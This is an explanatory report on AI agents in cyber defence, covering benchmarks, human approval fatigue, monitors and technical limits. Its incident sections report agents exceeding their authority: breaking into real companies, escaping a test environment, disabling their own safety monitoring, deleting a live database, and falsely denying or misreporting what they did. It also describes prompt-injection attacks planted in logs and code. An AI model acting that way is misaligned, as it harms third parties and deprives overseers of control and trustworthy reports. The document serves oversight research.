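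The result is encouraging but narrow. The researchers designed the arrangement after studying failures on the same alerts, so it may suit them unusually well. All but five of the attack alerts came from two kinds of scanning, an early and noisy stage of an attack. Attacks also made up 18% of the sample, compared with about 0.01% of alerts in the large operations centre that Ndichu and colleagues cite. The arrangement wrongly escalated roughly 12 of 1,022 harmless alerts. If one alert in 10,000 were real, the same error rate would produce about 117 false escalations for each real attack alert. At five minutes each, analysts would spend nearly ten hours on them, which is far less than the 833 hours needed to read every alert but still substantial work.

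Newer models do well on longer investigations. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested models on 31 questions from a public competition about a defaced website and a ransomware attack. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the points for less than $30 in model and tool fees. Spending more did not help much. Doubling one weaker model's budget raised its score from 73.0% to 73.9%, and the strongest models needed only a few well-chosen searches.

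These scores probably overstate what the models could do on a new case. The competition data has been public since 2017, and when Kassianik and colleagues took the tools away, some models still answered many questions correctly. For 23 of the 31 questions, the agent also received findings from earlier in the investigation, which gave it more information than a real analyst starts with.

In the same test, Claude Fable 5 refused part of the work in five of 93 attempts, because defensive questions can also trigger safeguards against helping attackers. A utility with nobody on duty at night would need another way to respond when its agent refuses.

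An agent can also reach a correct verdict through bad reasoning, so *SIR-Bench* (2026) scores agents on the specific facts they uncover. Its 794 test cases are built from 129 anonymised patterns of real incidents. The default in its scoring is that nothing happened unless the agent produces evidence beyond the alert itself. This evidence helps with oversight as well as accuracy, because an analyst can check a finding more easily than a bare verdict.

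### Containing an attack

Security agents have to respond to attacks as well as recognise them. In *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026), an agent has 15 steps to investigate and respond while a simulated attacker moves from a phishing email towards stealing data. The agent can isolate a computer, block a web domain or reset a user's account. Some of the emails and logs contain instructions that the attacker planted to mislead the agent. Barnes ran four leading models of the time through 40 incidents each.

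| Model | Incidents in which it took any containment action | Incidents with at least one wrong containment action | Containment actions taken after checking trusted evidence about the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 42.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 39.2% |

All four models identified the real threat when they acted, but they often also shut down computers and accounts that were not involved. A test of whether they could identify the attacker's machine would have missed this problem. Models that waited longer before acting tended to make fewer mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually investigated for about ten steps before acting and made the fewest wrong moves, but in 15 of the 40 incidents it did not contain the attack at all. The scoring did not penalise this, although a real attacker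 would have carried on.

The models took about 0.43 wrong containment actions for each correct one, so roughly three in ten were mistakes. In the earlier illustration, one proposal in a thousand was harmful, and review was worth its cost only when a harmful action would cause a loss of more than $31,250. If three proposals in ten are harmful and the other figures are unchanged, that threshold falls to about $104. A ten-minute wait for approval would then be justified even for locking a billing clerk's account, where a mistake costs $200.

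The rate on an ordinary night could be much lower. Every incident in the test involved an attack and misleading evidence, and the prompt listed all the containment tools, which may have encouraged their use. Forty incidents per model is also a small sample, the models date from late 2025, and Barnes had no scores from human analysts for comparison. Still, an organisation could not assume from these results that its own agent makes only one mistake in a thousand. It would have to measure the rate, including when an attacker is trying to raise it.

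### Finding and patching flaws

Automatic patching is older than language models. In the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest run by the US military research agency DARPA, programs scanned machines and installed patches by themselves on a closed network. Language-model agents can work on ordinary software, but they produce many false leads. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) tested eight models on finding vulnerabilities. The models often reported nonexistent flaws in source code, and the paper judged them not yet reliable for production use. Giving the agents a set method raised coverage above 50%, but controlling the false reports required a deterministic check, which gives the same answer every time.

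Patching is a better candidate for delegation than alert triage because its results can be checked. According to Shahriar and colleagues, defensive agents cluster in detection and repair, where they get immediate feedback that someone can verify. An engineer can run a known attack against patched software to see whether the attack still works. It is harder to tell whether the patch broke something else, such as the link between a new operating system and a twenty-year-old pump controller, because tests on the patched program alone can't show that.

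### Defending a whole network

In 2023 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and Britain's Alan Turing Institute examined whether software could defend a network without people. They expected this to be possible only "years into the future". Their report focused on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, usually in a simulator. They called for systems that people could observe, redirect and stop, and that would work on networks unlike those used in training.

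That caution has proved justified for reinforcement learning. Many defenders trained this way still work only on the network they trained on, and must be retrained when a computer joins or leaves. Dudman and Bull (2025) describe a defender that can protect network segments of different sizes without retraining in *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks*. They tested it in CAGE Challenge 4, a simulator in which five defending agents protect a network against a scripted attacker.

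CAGE 4 is the field's main way of comparing such defenders, but its scores are less informative than they look. In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) rebuilt the two leading defenders whose code is public. One of them, KEEP, restored computers from clean copies to remove the attacker, but only 45.6% of those restorations were justified by KEEP's own standard. When the researchers changed the simulated attacker to focus on disruption, KEEP's losses grew about sixfold. A defender's score against one scripted attacker is therefore weak evidence of how it would do against another.

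Chance also affects the ranking. Two runs of the same defender could differ by up to 14.9 points, while only 4.65 points separated first and second place on the leaderboard. The simulator deducts a point for every restoration, even one it never carries out, and these deductions made up 41.4% of KEEP's losses. The published reward tables do not list this penalty. As of November 2026, Rice and colleagues knew of no defender in production that had learned its responses through reinforcement learning.

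Language-model agents have advanced faster. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested an attacking agent on practice networks made of real software, first undefended and then defended by agents. On two networks, of six and 30 machines, the best defensive arrangement cut the share of targets captured from 100% to zero. In a military-grade exercise, the attacker captured all 16 machines when they were undefended and none when agents defended them. On a more complicated company network, defence slowed the attacker to a third of its earlier pace and reduced the number of machines it captured by 45%.

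Those defenders used Claude Opus 4.6. A smaller model, alias2-mini, detected the attacker ten times faster on the company network, but it failed to change stolen passwords and locked itself out, so the attacker still took 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defence. On the military exercise, the smaller model did as well as the larger one, partly because that network was already well protected.

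The experiments counted captured targets and machines but did not measure how much service ordinary users lost, so a defender that disconnected everything could score perfectly. Some of the researchers also work for the company that supplied the harder practice networks. Still, the results are a large advance since 2023, when the leading approach was a program trained in a simplified simulator. An agent can now protect some realistic networks by itself for the length of an exercise, but nobody has shown that it can do so for months on a network that people are using for work.

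### Evidence from working operations centres

In their survey of research on alert screening, Ndichu and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not yet support fully autonomous AI decisions in security-critical work at an operations centre. Of their 87 core studies, only nine used real operational data or deployments. Sixty-five relied on public benchmarks or detailed simulations, and 13 on more limited evidence. Only one of the 87 tested the same approach in more than one environment, which is a serious gap because a model can learn patterns specific to one company's network and fail on another's.

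Some of the best field results come from narrower tools that keep analysts involved. DeepCASE groups similar sequences of events so that an analyst can judge a whole group at once. In the evaluation cited in the survey, it cut analysts' workload by about 90%. Language models have mostly worked as assistants. Over ten months at one operations centre, 45 analysts sent GPT-4 3,090 queries, most often to understand commands or edit text. In a Microsoft trial with 149 novice analysts, those with an AI assistant were 25.9% faster and 7% more accurate than those without. Microsoft was testing its own product, and the trial did not test an agent working alone.

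The survey closed its main search in April 2026, before some of the newer tests. Those tests improve the evidence on what agents can do, but they are benchmarks and don't provide the missing field evidence. The verdict applies to agents that decide for themselves when to isolate or rebuild a computer, not to every automatic response. Rice and colleagues note that automated systems already take these steps without a person's approval by following written procedures.

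### Manipulation through what an agent reads

Prompt injection works because a language model receives its operator's instructions, the user's request and the document it is examining as one sequence of text. A conventional database program, by contrast, can keep commands and data in separate channels. Training makes a language model more likely to follow the operator than the document, but nothing in the model enforces the distinction, so text in the document can redirect the agent.

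The problem is hard to avoid in security work because attackers write much of what a security agent has to read, including phishing emails, malicious code and some of the text in log files. A single planted log entry might therefore be enough to make an agent isolate a system needlessly.

Better models resist crude attempts to mislead them. In Barnes's test, obvious commands to ignore earlier instructions misled the agents in at most 7% of incidents, but instructions disguised as a natural part of the investigation succeeded in 15% to 25%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the fewest wrong containment decisions but still followed disguised instructions in 20% of incidents, so its general caution did not protect it from this attack.

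How often agents fail under attack also depends on the task. *StateFence* (2026) examined 1,024 runs, split evenly among four tasks, in which attackers had contaminated the evidence given to security agents. Agents failed half of the alert-triage runs but only about 14% of the incident-response runs. In a separate test on public security data, the paper's proposed defence still let 8.59% of attacks succeed. Blocking suspicious text more aggressively may also remove the address or file name that an analyst needs to trace the intruder.

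In 2026 Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, asked agents built by Anthropic and OpenAI to check untrusted software for security problems, a common defensive task. Instructions hidden in the software let an attacker use the agents to run commands on the machine doing the check. The agents' existing safeguards did not stop the attack.

The institute concludes that such agents are "not fit for purpose" in safety-critical and national-security settings, and advises against using them for cyber defence or critical infrastructure. It argues that the flaw is in the design of language models, so better training can reduce successful attacks but can't rule them out. It also considers human approval insufficient, because people under time pressure tend to accept what the agent proposes.

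The usual reply is to accept the flaw and try to limit its consequences from outside the model. The utility's cap of three isolations an hour, for example, would still apply to a hijacked agent, because separate software enforces it regardless of what the agent reads. Shahriar and colleagues found no single defence that performs well on robustness, coverage, cost and scale together, and stronger protection generally made agents slower and more expensive. But an outside limit can work without stopping every injection, as long as it keeps the damage from a successful one tolerable.

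That reply works well for containment on an office network, where the worst permitted outcome may be a short outage. It is weaker for pump settings, because an attacker who controls the agent could misuse the permission the job requires. It is weakest for alert triage, because a hijacked agent can declare an attack harmless without any special access right. AI Now's warning also covers agents like this, whose output only informs security decisions. Limits on actions therefore need to be combined with some independent check on what the agent reports.

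### Agents that went beyond their task

An AI agent can exceed its authority without being tricked. In a September 2026 assessment, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described four cases in which its models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. Each model was told to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional network and that it had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open. The models also ran without the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks.

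The consequences differed:

- Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful package in a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, copied user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into other organisations' accounts but stopped once its reasoning concluded that they were real.
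- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it failed to abort its task.

Anthropic first described the cases as closer to operational failures, in which the models mistook the internet for part of the exercise. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models themselves had behaved badly, by interpreting evidence in whatever way let them continue and by pursuing the task recklessly. When investigators replayed parts of the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model still took offensive actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic found no sign that the models had hidden their actions or pursued goals of their own.

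These models had instructions to attack something, and Anthropic considers similar behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. A defensive agent has different instructions, but the tendency to explain away contrary evidence could still cause harm. If the utility's agent mistook the night operator's pressure change for an attack, it might treat each new sign of normal work as further proof and take further action.

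Anthropic also found that its newer AI monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught the behaviour. A different monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it concluded from that reasoning that the systems were simulated. A monitor that judges an agent's commands without relying on its explanation is less likely to make this mistake.

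Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions on the internet during a test in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it access. In July, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had escaped a test environment and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos treats these cases mainly as containment failures that long-established security practice could have prevented. Anthropic agrees that proper isolation would have prevented its own incidents, but argues that a model should also behave well when isolation fails.

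OpenAI has also reported overreach by agents in its own operations. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) describes two cases that the company disclosed in October. In both, agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the safety monitoring that applied to them, and one then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested that the agents might have been too persistent in pursuing their tasks, but said it had no satisfying explanation. This failure is especially awkward for a security team because an agent may have to maintain the same monitoring that the team uses to check it.

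In June, another OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Because of the three-month delay, the affected organisation could not promptly undo the agent's actions or check for itself what the agent had reached.

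### Ordinary errors with wide access

Some of the plainest failures happened during ordinary use, without an attacker or a security test. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent made by Replit had deleted the live database of an application he was building, although he had told it to make no changes. The agent also told him that the data could not be recovered, but a rollback restored it. Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would separate test databases from live ones. This separation prevents the same accident even if an agent ignores an instruction to make no changes.

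The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Amazon engineers had let Kiro, the company's AI coding tool, change a system used by its cloud customers. According to the report, Kiro chose to delete and recreate the system's environment, and a 13-hour interruption followed in December 2025. Amazon instead attributed the interruption to a person's error in setting access rights and said that any other tool could have caused it. It then required a second engineer to review access to production systems. In March the newspaper reported that junior and mid-level engineers also needed a senior colleague's approval for changes made with AI. Amazon replied that only one of the outages under discussion had involved AI tools.

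Both accounts of the December interruption can be true. The engineer's access rights made the damage possible, and the tool chose a drastic way to solve a problem. For the utility, the first explanation suggests narrowing access, which would limit every person and tool that uses the account. The second suggests using a better model, which would only make such bad choices less frequent. Amazon has strong reasons to promote AI tools and plenty of expertise in running them, yet it decided that having a person review production access was worth the cost.

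### Why incidents do not give an error rate

Incident reports show what can go wrong but rarely how often, because companies seldom publish a denominator, such as the number of times an agent had the chance to make the same mistake. When Replit's agent deleted a database, nobody outside the company could tell whether that was one deletion in a thousand sessions or one in ten million.

Anthropic's investigation is a rare exception, but the failure rate depends on what is counted. According to Anthropic, its July review covered 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Six of those runs, or about one in 23,500, belonged to the three incidents it found. The company later searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found seven harmful runs, including the fourth incident, or about one in 69 million. But when it recreated a situation like the one Mythos 5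 had faced, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

The three figures measure different things. The lowest includes a vast number of transcripts in which a break-in was never possible, while the highest comes from a situation built to provoke the behaviour. An organisation deciding whether to let an agent act alone needs to know how often such situations will arise on its own network, which none of the figures measures. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes Anthropic's warning in July that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison between models.

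Disclosure is uneven too. Anthropic reviewed its old test runs after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and its first search missed one of the four incidents. The public learned of the Amazon outage from a newspaper. A company whose agent disconnects a server for an hour has little reason to tell anyone, and a company whose agent wrongly closes an alert may not know that anything happened. Research has a similar bias. Ndichu and colleagues found very few well-documented negative results in the studies they reviewed. A rise in reported incidents can therefore mean that agents are failing more often, that more organisations are using them, or that companies have started looking for failures.

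## Why human approval weakens as the number of decisions grows

An organisation that doesn't know how often its agent makes mistakes can have a person approve each action. This safeguard works only if the person notices the harmful proposals. In recent experiments, people missed many of them and tended to miss more after a long run of harmless ones.

### One approval

At 3 a.m. the water utility's agent asks an analyst for permission to isolate an office computer. The prompt shows the machine's name, a one-line reason and two buttons. To judge the request, the analyst needs to know who uses the machine, which log entries the agent relied on and whether an attacker could have planted them. The analyst also needs to know what else the agent has done that night, because steps that are individually permitted can be harmful together.

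*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how much it helps to show reviewers more of this history. Each of 80 volunteers judged 12 requests from an agent, six of which broke the user's instructions. The volunteers were in four groups of 20, and each group saw a different kind of prompt. In the main example, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent later asks to send the auditor a file. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, but the agent filled the file with raw invoice rows several steps earlier.

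| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a summary of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

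Reviewers with more information made better decisions but took about twice as long. The groups were too small to show whether the summary was better than the plain log. The summary did no better than the log on violations that depended on a chain of steps, where volunteers approved seven of 30 with either prompt.

A summary can also be wrong, especially if the agent writes it. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) cites a study, covering 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, in which summaries written by AI alone often left out critical details or introduced errors. An analyst who checks a proposal only against the agent's summary can't see what the summary left out.

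Refusing also takes more work than approving. An analyst can approve with one click, but one who refuses has to investigate, find another way to contain the threat and perhaps explain the decision if an intruder gets through. The agent may then make a slightly different request. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about such requests for *Let the Agent Do It?*. They recommend letting users reject a whole approach as well as a single action, and showing clearly whether an action can be undone.

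Many people turn approval prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files. In 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking, and 31 involved prompts that did not show what a command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

### A day's work

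Suppose the utility's agent makes 2,000 proposals a day and each takes two minutes to review. Reviewing them all takes about 67 hours, or more than eight full shifts. If one proposal in a thousand is harmful, the whole team sees two harmful proposals a day, and each analyst sees one about every four working days.

If the utility assigns only one analyst, that person has about 14 seconds for each proposal. With the shortest prompt, Hossain's volunteers took slightly longer than that and still approved more than half of the harmful requests. Reviewing every proposal using the prompt with the summary would take about 18 hours of analyst time a day. If analysts refused 14% of legitimate proposals, as the volunteers did, they would block about 280 harmless actions a day to stop one or two harmful ones.

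The volunteers had good reason to be suspicious, because half of the requests they reviewed were harmful. In ordinary work harmful proposals are rare, so an analyst who refused as often would soon learn that nearly every refusal was a mistake, and would probably become more lenient. That is reasonable, but it lets more of the harmful proposals through. A reviewer's success rate in a test full of attacks therefore probably overstates how well the same person would do on an ordinary day.

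### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue means that people pay less attention when they have to approve many actions, nearly all of them harmless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who used the company's coding agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

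That decline is consistent with fatigue, although the testers who reached 50 requests may also have been those who clicked through fastest. Fatigue can't explain why about 83% approved the command early on. The testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose, so analysts protecting a real network may do better. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it used the experiment to justify replacing most of these requests with an automatic check. Still, a drop in the rejection rate from 17% to 5% would more than triple the loss needed to justify a review.

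A similar trend appears in ordinary work. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. Across 11,429 reviews over about seven months, the approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of reviewers' experience to 42.4% in the last tenth. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%. Approval of code written by people fell over the same period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

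Better agents could also explain the rise. Yu and colleagues think habit is the more likely cause, because the reviewers who began approving more also commented less. But better code also needs fewer comments, and the researchers had no direct measure of code quality. To separate the explanations, someone would have to check whether the later approvals let more bugs through.

### Automation bias

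Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's proposal despite contrary evidence. It can affect even a well-rested analyst on the first case of the day. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes following incorrect advice from missing a problem that the machine did not flag. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026) cites a 1999 flight-simulator experiment by Skitka and colleagues, in which people with an automated aid missed 41% of the events it failed to report, while people without one missed 3%. In a SOC, the equivalent is an attack that nobody looks for because the agent raised no alarm.

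Experts also follow bad advice. In an experiment reported in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample, then judged again after seeing an AI's estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, they replaced a correct judgement with the AI's wrong one. In another 29, they corrected their own mistake. Time pressure did not make the harmful switches more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

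The medical experts had recorded their own view before they saw the AI's, which usually reduces over-reliance. A SOC analyst normally sees the agent's verdict first, so the rate of over-reliance could be higher in a SOC. The rate also differs between groups. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) gave people easy identification tasks with AI advice that was sometimes wrong. Cadets at the US Military Academy followed the wrong advice an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the general public. Military training may have helped the cadets, but the academy also selects them, so the comparison can't show how much training would help SOC analysts.

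*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) gathered the views of staff at several security operations centres and found that over-reliance on language models was one of their central concerns.

### Loss of skill

An attentive and sceptical analyst can still fail if they no longer know how to investigate. Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that people who lose practice because a machine does their work still have to take over in the hardest cases. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing AI agents gradually weakens the abilities it requires.

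The evidence that people lose skill by relying on AI is weaker than the evidence for fatigue or automation bias. Salerno and colleagues cite a study in which students using coding agents completed more tasks at first but understood the code less well. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people who write essays with a language model show less connectivity between brain regions. Neither result shows that experienced analysts get worse after years of approving an agent's decisions. The concern is plausible, but a utility would have to test its own staff over time to know whether it applies to them.

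A break can restore a tired analyst's attention but not lost skill. More time per case doesn't necessarily remove automation bias, since the analyst can spend it reading the agent's reasons for a wrong conclusion. Explanations can increase over-reliance, as *Trusting the Tool* notes, unless they make the answer easy to check.

### What users of coding agents do

Anthropic has published the most detailed data on how people supervise agents. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of requests for permission to take a single action, but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Anthropic also reports that 62% of users have at some point switched permission checks off or told the agent to stop asking about system commands.

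Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5% for new users.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The high rejection rate for plans, 39%, supports this because it shows that people who click through single requests still examine larger decisions. But users may reject a plan because they prefer another design, so the rate doesn't measure how often they spot danger.

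Users interrupt mostly for practical reasons. In 32% of interruptions the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users are clearly watching some of the time, but the figures don't show whether they would stop a dangerous command in time. The data are consistent with experienced users directing their attention better when checking the quality of the work, but being careless about its security.

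Coding is also easier to supervise than security work. A programmer can test an agent's code and compare it with the old version before anyone uses it. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) describes a level of autonomy at which a person reviews the finished result, such as a proposed change to a program, instead of approving each step. A containment action can't be reviewed this way before it takes effect, because the computer is already offline by the time the action is finished.

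A programmer also knows what they asked for, whereas an analyst receives proposals about machines and people they may never have dealt with, based on evidence an attacker may have written. But SOC analysts learn on the job to look for deception, and they can reverse many containment actions in minutes. The coding data are therefore good reason to expect approval fatigue in a SOC, but little reason to assume that experienced analysts will interrupt an agent at the right moment.

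### Ways to improve review

The most direct way to reduce fatigue is to ask people to approve fewer actions. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a prototype at Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, that automatically approved the routine 90% of an agent's actions and sent sensitive ones to a person. With the same split, people would review only 200 of the utility's 2,000 daily proposals, which one analyst could do in just under seven hours.

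*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes on the first 25 proposals and then becomes steadily less reliable. When the system referred every action to this reviewer, 57% of harmful actions got through, compared with 42% when it referred 64% of actions. Attackers who exploited the reviewer's fatigue by hiding one malicious action behind 50 harmless ones succeeded 40% of the time against a system that referred most routine actions, and never against one that referred about a quarter. These results follow from Turan's assumptions about fatigue and still need testing on people.

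People do not necessarily become stricter when they receive fewer approval requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages. Participants who reviewed the actions one at a time blocked 59.6% of those seven. Another group first set each of four kinds of action to "allow", "ask" or "never". They saw 10.9 requests on average instead of 18, but blocked only 39.6% of the seven.

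People in that group chose "ask" for 81% of their rules and then approved two-thirds of the unauthorised actions they were asked about. Eighteen actions are probably too few to cause much fatigue, so the experiment couldn't show the main benefit of cutting requests, which is less fatigue. It does show that an organisation gains little by marking an action as sensitive if its reviewers approve it anyway. For some actions, a "never" rule would protect the organisation better.

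Batch review also reduces the number of decisions, which helps with fatigue, and it helps reviewers notice harmful combinations of actions. For example, an analyst reviewing one plan to isolate six infected laptops could notice that two of them belong to the only engineers on call. The main evidence is the difference in rejection rates between plans and single requests, which is only suggestive. But a mistaken approval does more damage when it covers six machines, and the agent may depart from its plan. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated a plan as a reliable guide to what the agent would do.

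With a veto system, the agent waits ten minutes and then acts unless someone objects. This saves clicks but doesn't make anyone more attentive. If the analyst is asleep, the agent goes ahead, whereas a system that needs approval would do nothing. None of the experiments above tested this design. It suits a software update that staff can roll back, provided somebody is on duty to object.

The utility could address inattention by planting test cases. If it added 20 fake harmful proposals a day, analysts would meet a harmful one about every 92 proposals instead of every 1,000, and would spend 40 more minutes a day on reviews. The software must ensure that approving a fake has no effect, as Anthropic did by changing only the text that its testers saw. If the team caught around 80% of the fakes, five days of tests would also measure its catch rate to within roughly eight percentage points. Anthropic's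 experiment shows that planted cases can measure attention, but not that they improve it. The results may also be misleading if analysts learn to recognise the fakes.

To reduce automation bias, an analyst can investigate a sample of cases before seeing the agent's verdict. The practice also helps prevent loss of skill, and the investigations reveal some of the agent's mistakes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends getting an independent judgement first and auditing a sample of cases in which the reviewer agreed with the machine. Investigating every proposal independently would use up most of the time the agent saves, so it makes sense only for a sample or for the most serious actions.

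A second human reviewer may catch what a tired or inexperienced colleague misses. But if each reviewer catches only 13.6% of harmful commands, as in Anthropic's experiment, two working independently catch about 25% at twice the cost. Each may also rely on the other to look carefully. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* cites research by DORA, a programme that studies software delivery, in which changes that needed approval from outside boards took longer and failed no less often. This is a correlation, and companies with fragile systems may be more likely to set up such boards. A second reviewer is more useful if they have different information from the first, as when a pump operator checks a security analyst's decision.

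AI help for the reviewer has the strongest experimental support. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands its testers saw, and it did not get worse during long sessions. The testers caught six of the 116 commands the check missed, so combining the two would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The check is less reliable on harder cases. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. In these misses, it usually identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that in an outside test of deliberately ambiguous requests, the check missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped. A person who knows what the organisation intended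 may help much more in such cases than in a test with one plainly dangerous command.

### Whether approval still has a use at machine speed

In Security Management's *The Authority Gap*, Steve Tidwell, a director of threat management in the aerospace and defence industry, calls reliance on a human in the loop "a dangerous fallacy" for fast-moving agents. He argues that people cannot audit reasoning at machine speed, so they end up approving actions without properly checking them, while still slowing everything down. He wants people to audit the rules that govern agents, instead of auditing individual actions.

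The evidence on fatigue supports his argument when an agent makes thousands of routine proposals, but he would still have the agent ask a supervisor before doing something unusual. Anthropic likewise recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves, even when its automatic check is on.

People can review decisions much more carefully when there are few of them. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public interface were irreversible. Its own model classified the actions, and about half were in software engineering, so a utility's share may differ. At that rate, 2,000 proposals a day would include 16 irreversible ones. An analyst could spend ten minutes on each in under three hours, which is enough time to read the original logs and phone the person whose computer or pump is affected.

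Cutting the number of reviews does not alone solve the problem of rare errors. If one in a thousand of those 16 daily proposals were harmful, the analyst would see one about every two months and might stop expecting it. If both of the day's harmful proposals were among the 16, one in eight would be harmful, giving the analyst good reason to stay alert. The benefit depends on how well the utility picks out the dangerous actions, and automatic sorting makes mistakes. A model that Yan tested, which sorted software tools by their consequences, failed to stop 14% of the tools that a rule should have blocked.

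This is a reason for the utility to keep human approval for changes to pump settings, which are infrequent, and the operator on duty knows the plant well enough to disagree with the agent. Having people approve every closed alert would bring back the eight shifts of work, so the utility could only check a random sample of those.

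## Technical limits needed before an agent acts without approval

If people can closely examine only a few of an agent's actions, something else has to contain the damage from the rest. Limits enforced outside the model can do this even when an attacker has hijacked the agent. The utility still has to decide how much damage it can accept from an action that stays within every limit.

### One request through the layers

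At 2 a.m. the utility's agent decides to isolate a billing clerk's computer. Seven layers of protection can apply to that one request.

First, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that each agent have its own identity and cryptographic keys, and that systems refuse any agent missing from a central register. If an agent used an administrator's login instead, it would gain all of the administrator's rights, and nobody could cut it off without locking out the administrator too. A separate identity stops an impostor who lacks the keys, but not an attacker who hijacks the agent, because the hijacked agent still has a genuine identity and its actions look legitimate.

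The agent next requests a credential, a digital pass that lets it isolate this one computer and expires after five minutes. An intruder who copies the pass has little time to use it, whereas a permanent password might work for years. But a hijacked agent can ask for another. The service that issues the passes also becomes a security-critical system. Anyone who controls it can get into every system it covers, and if it breaks down at 2 a.m., the agent can't isolate anything.

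A separate program then checks the request against written rules on which computers this agent may isolate. With suitable rules, this check would also stop an update agent from deleting firewall logs. The check has to run for every request. In an example from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an organisation grants a customer-support agent broad access at start-up and keeps relying on those approvals. An attacker who takes over one of the agent's add-on tools can then reach sensitive account functions.

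Rules also depend on accurate records. If the utility's inventory lists the engineers' computer as an ordinary office machine, the check will let the agent isolate it. OpenAI made a comparable mistake in July 2025. According to its *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search*, engineers released a faulty code change to a cluster of computers that mainly managed low-priority work but also managed some live services, and ChatGPT's search function had errors for about 35 minutes.

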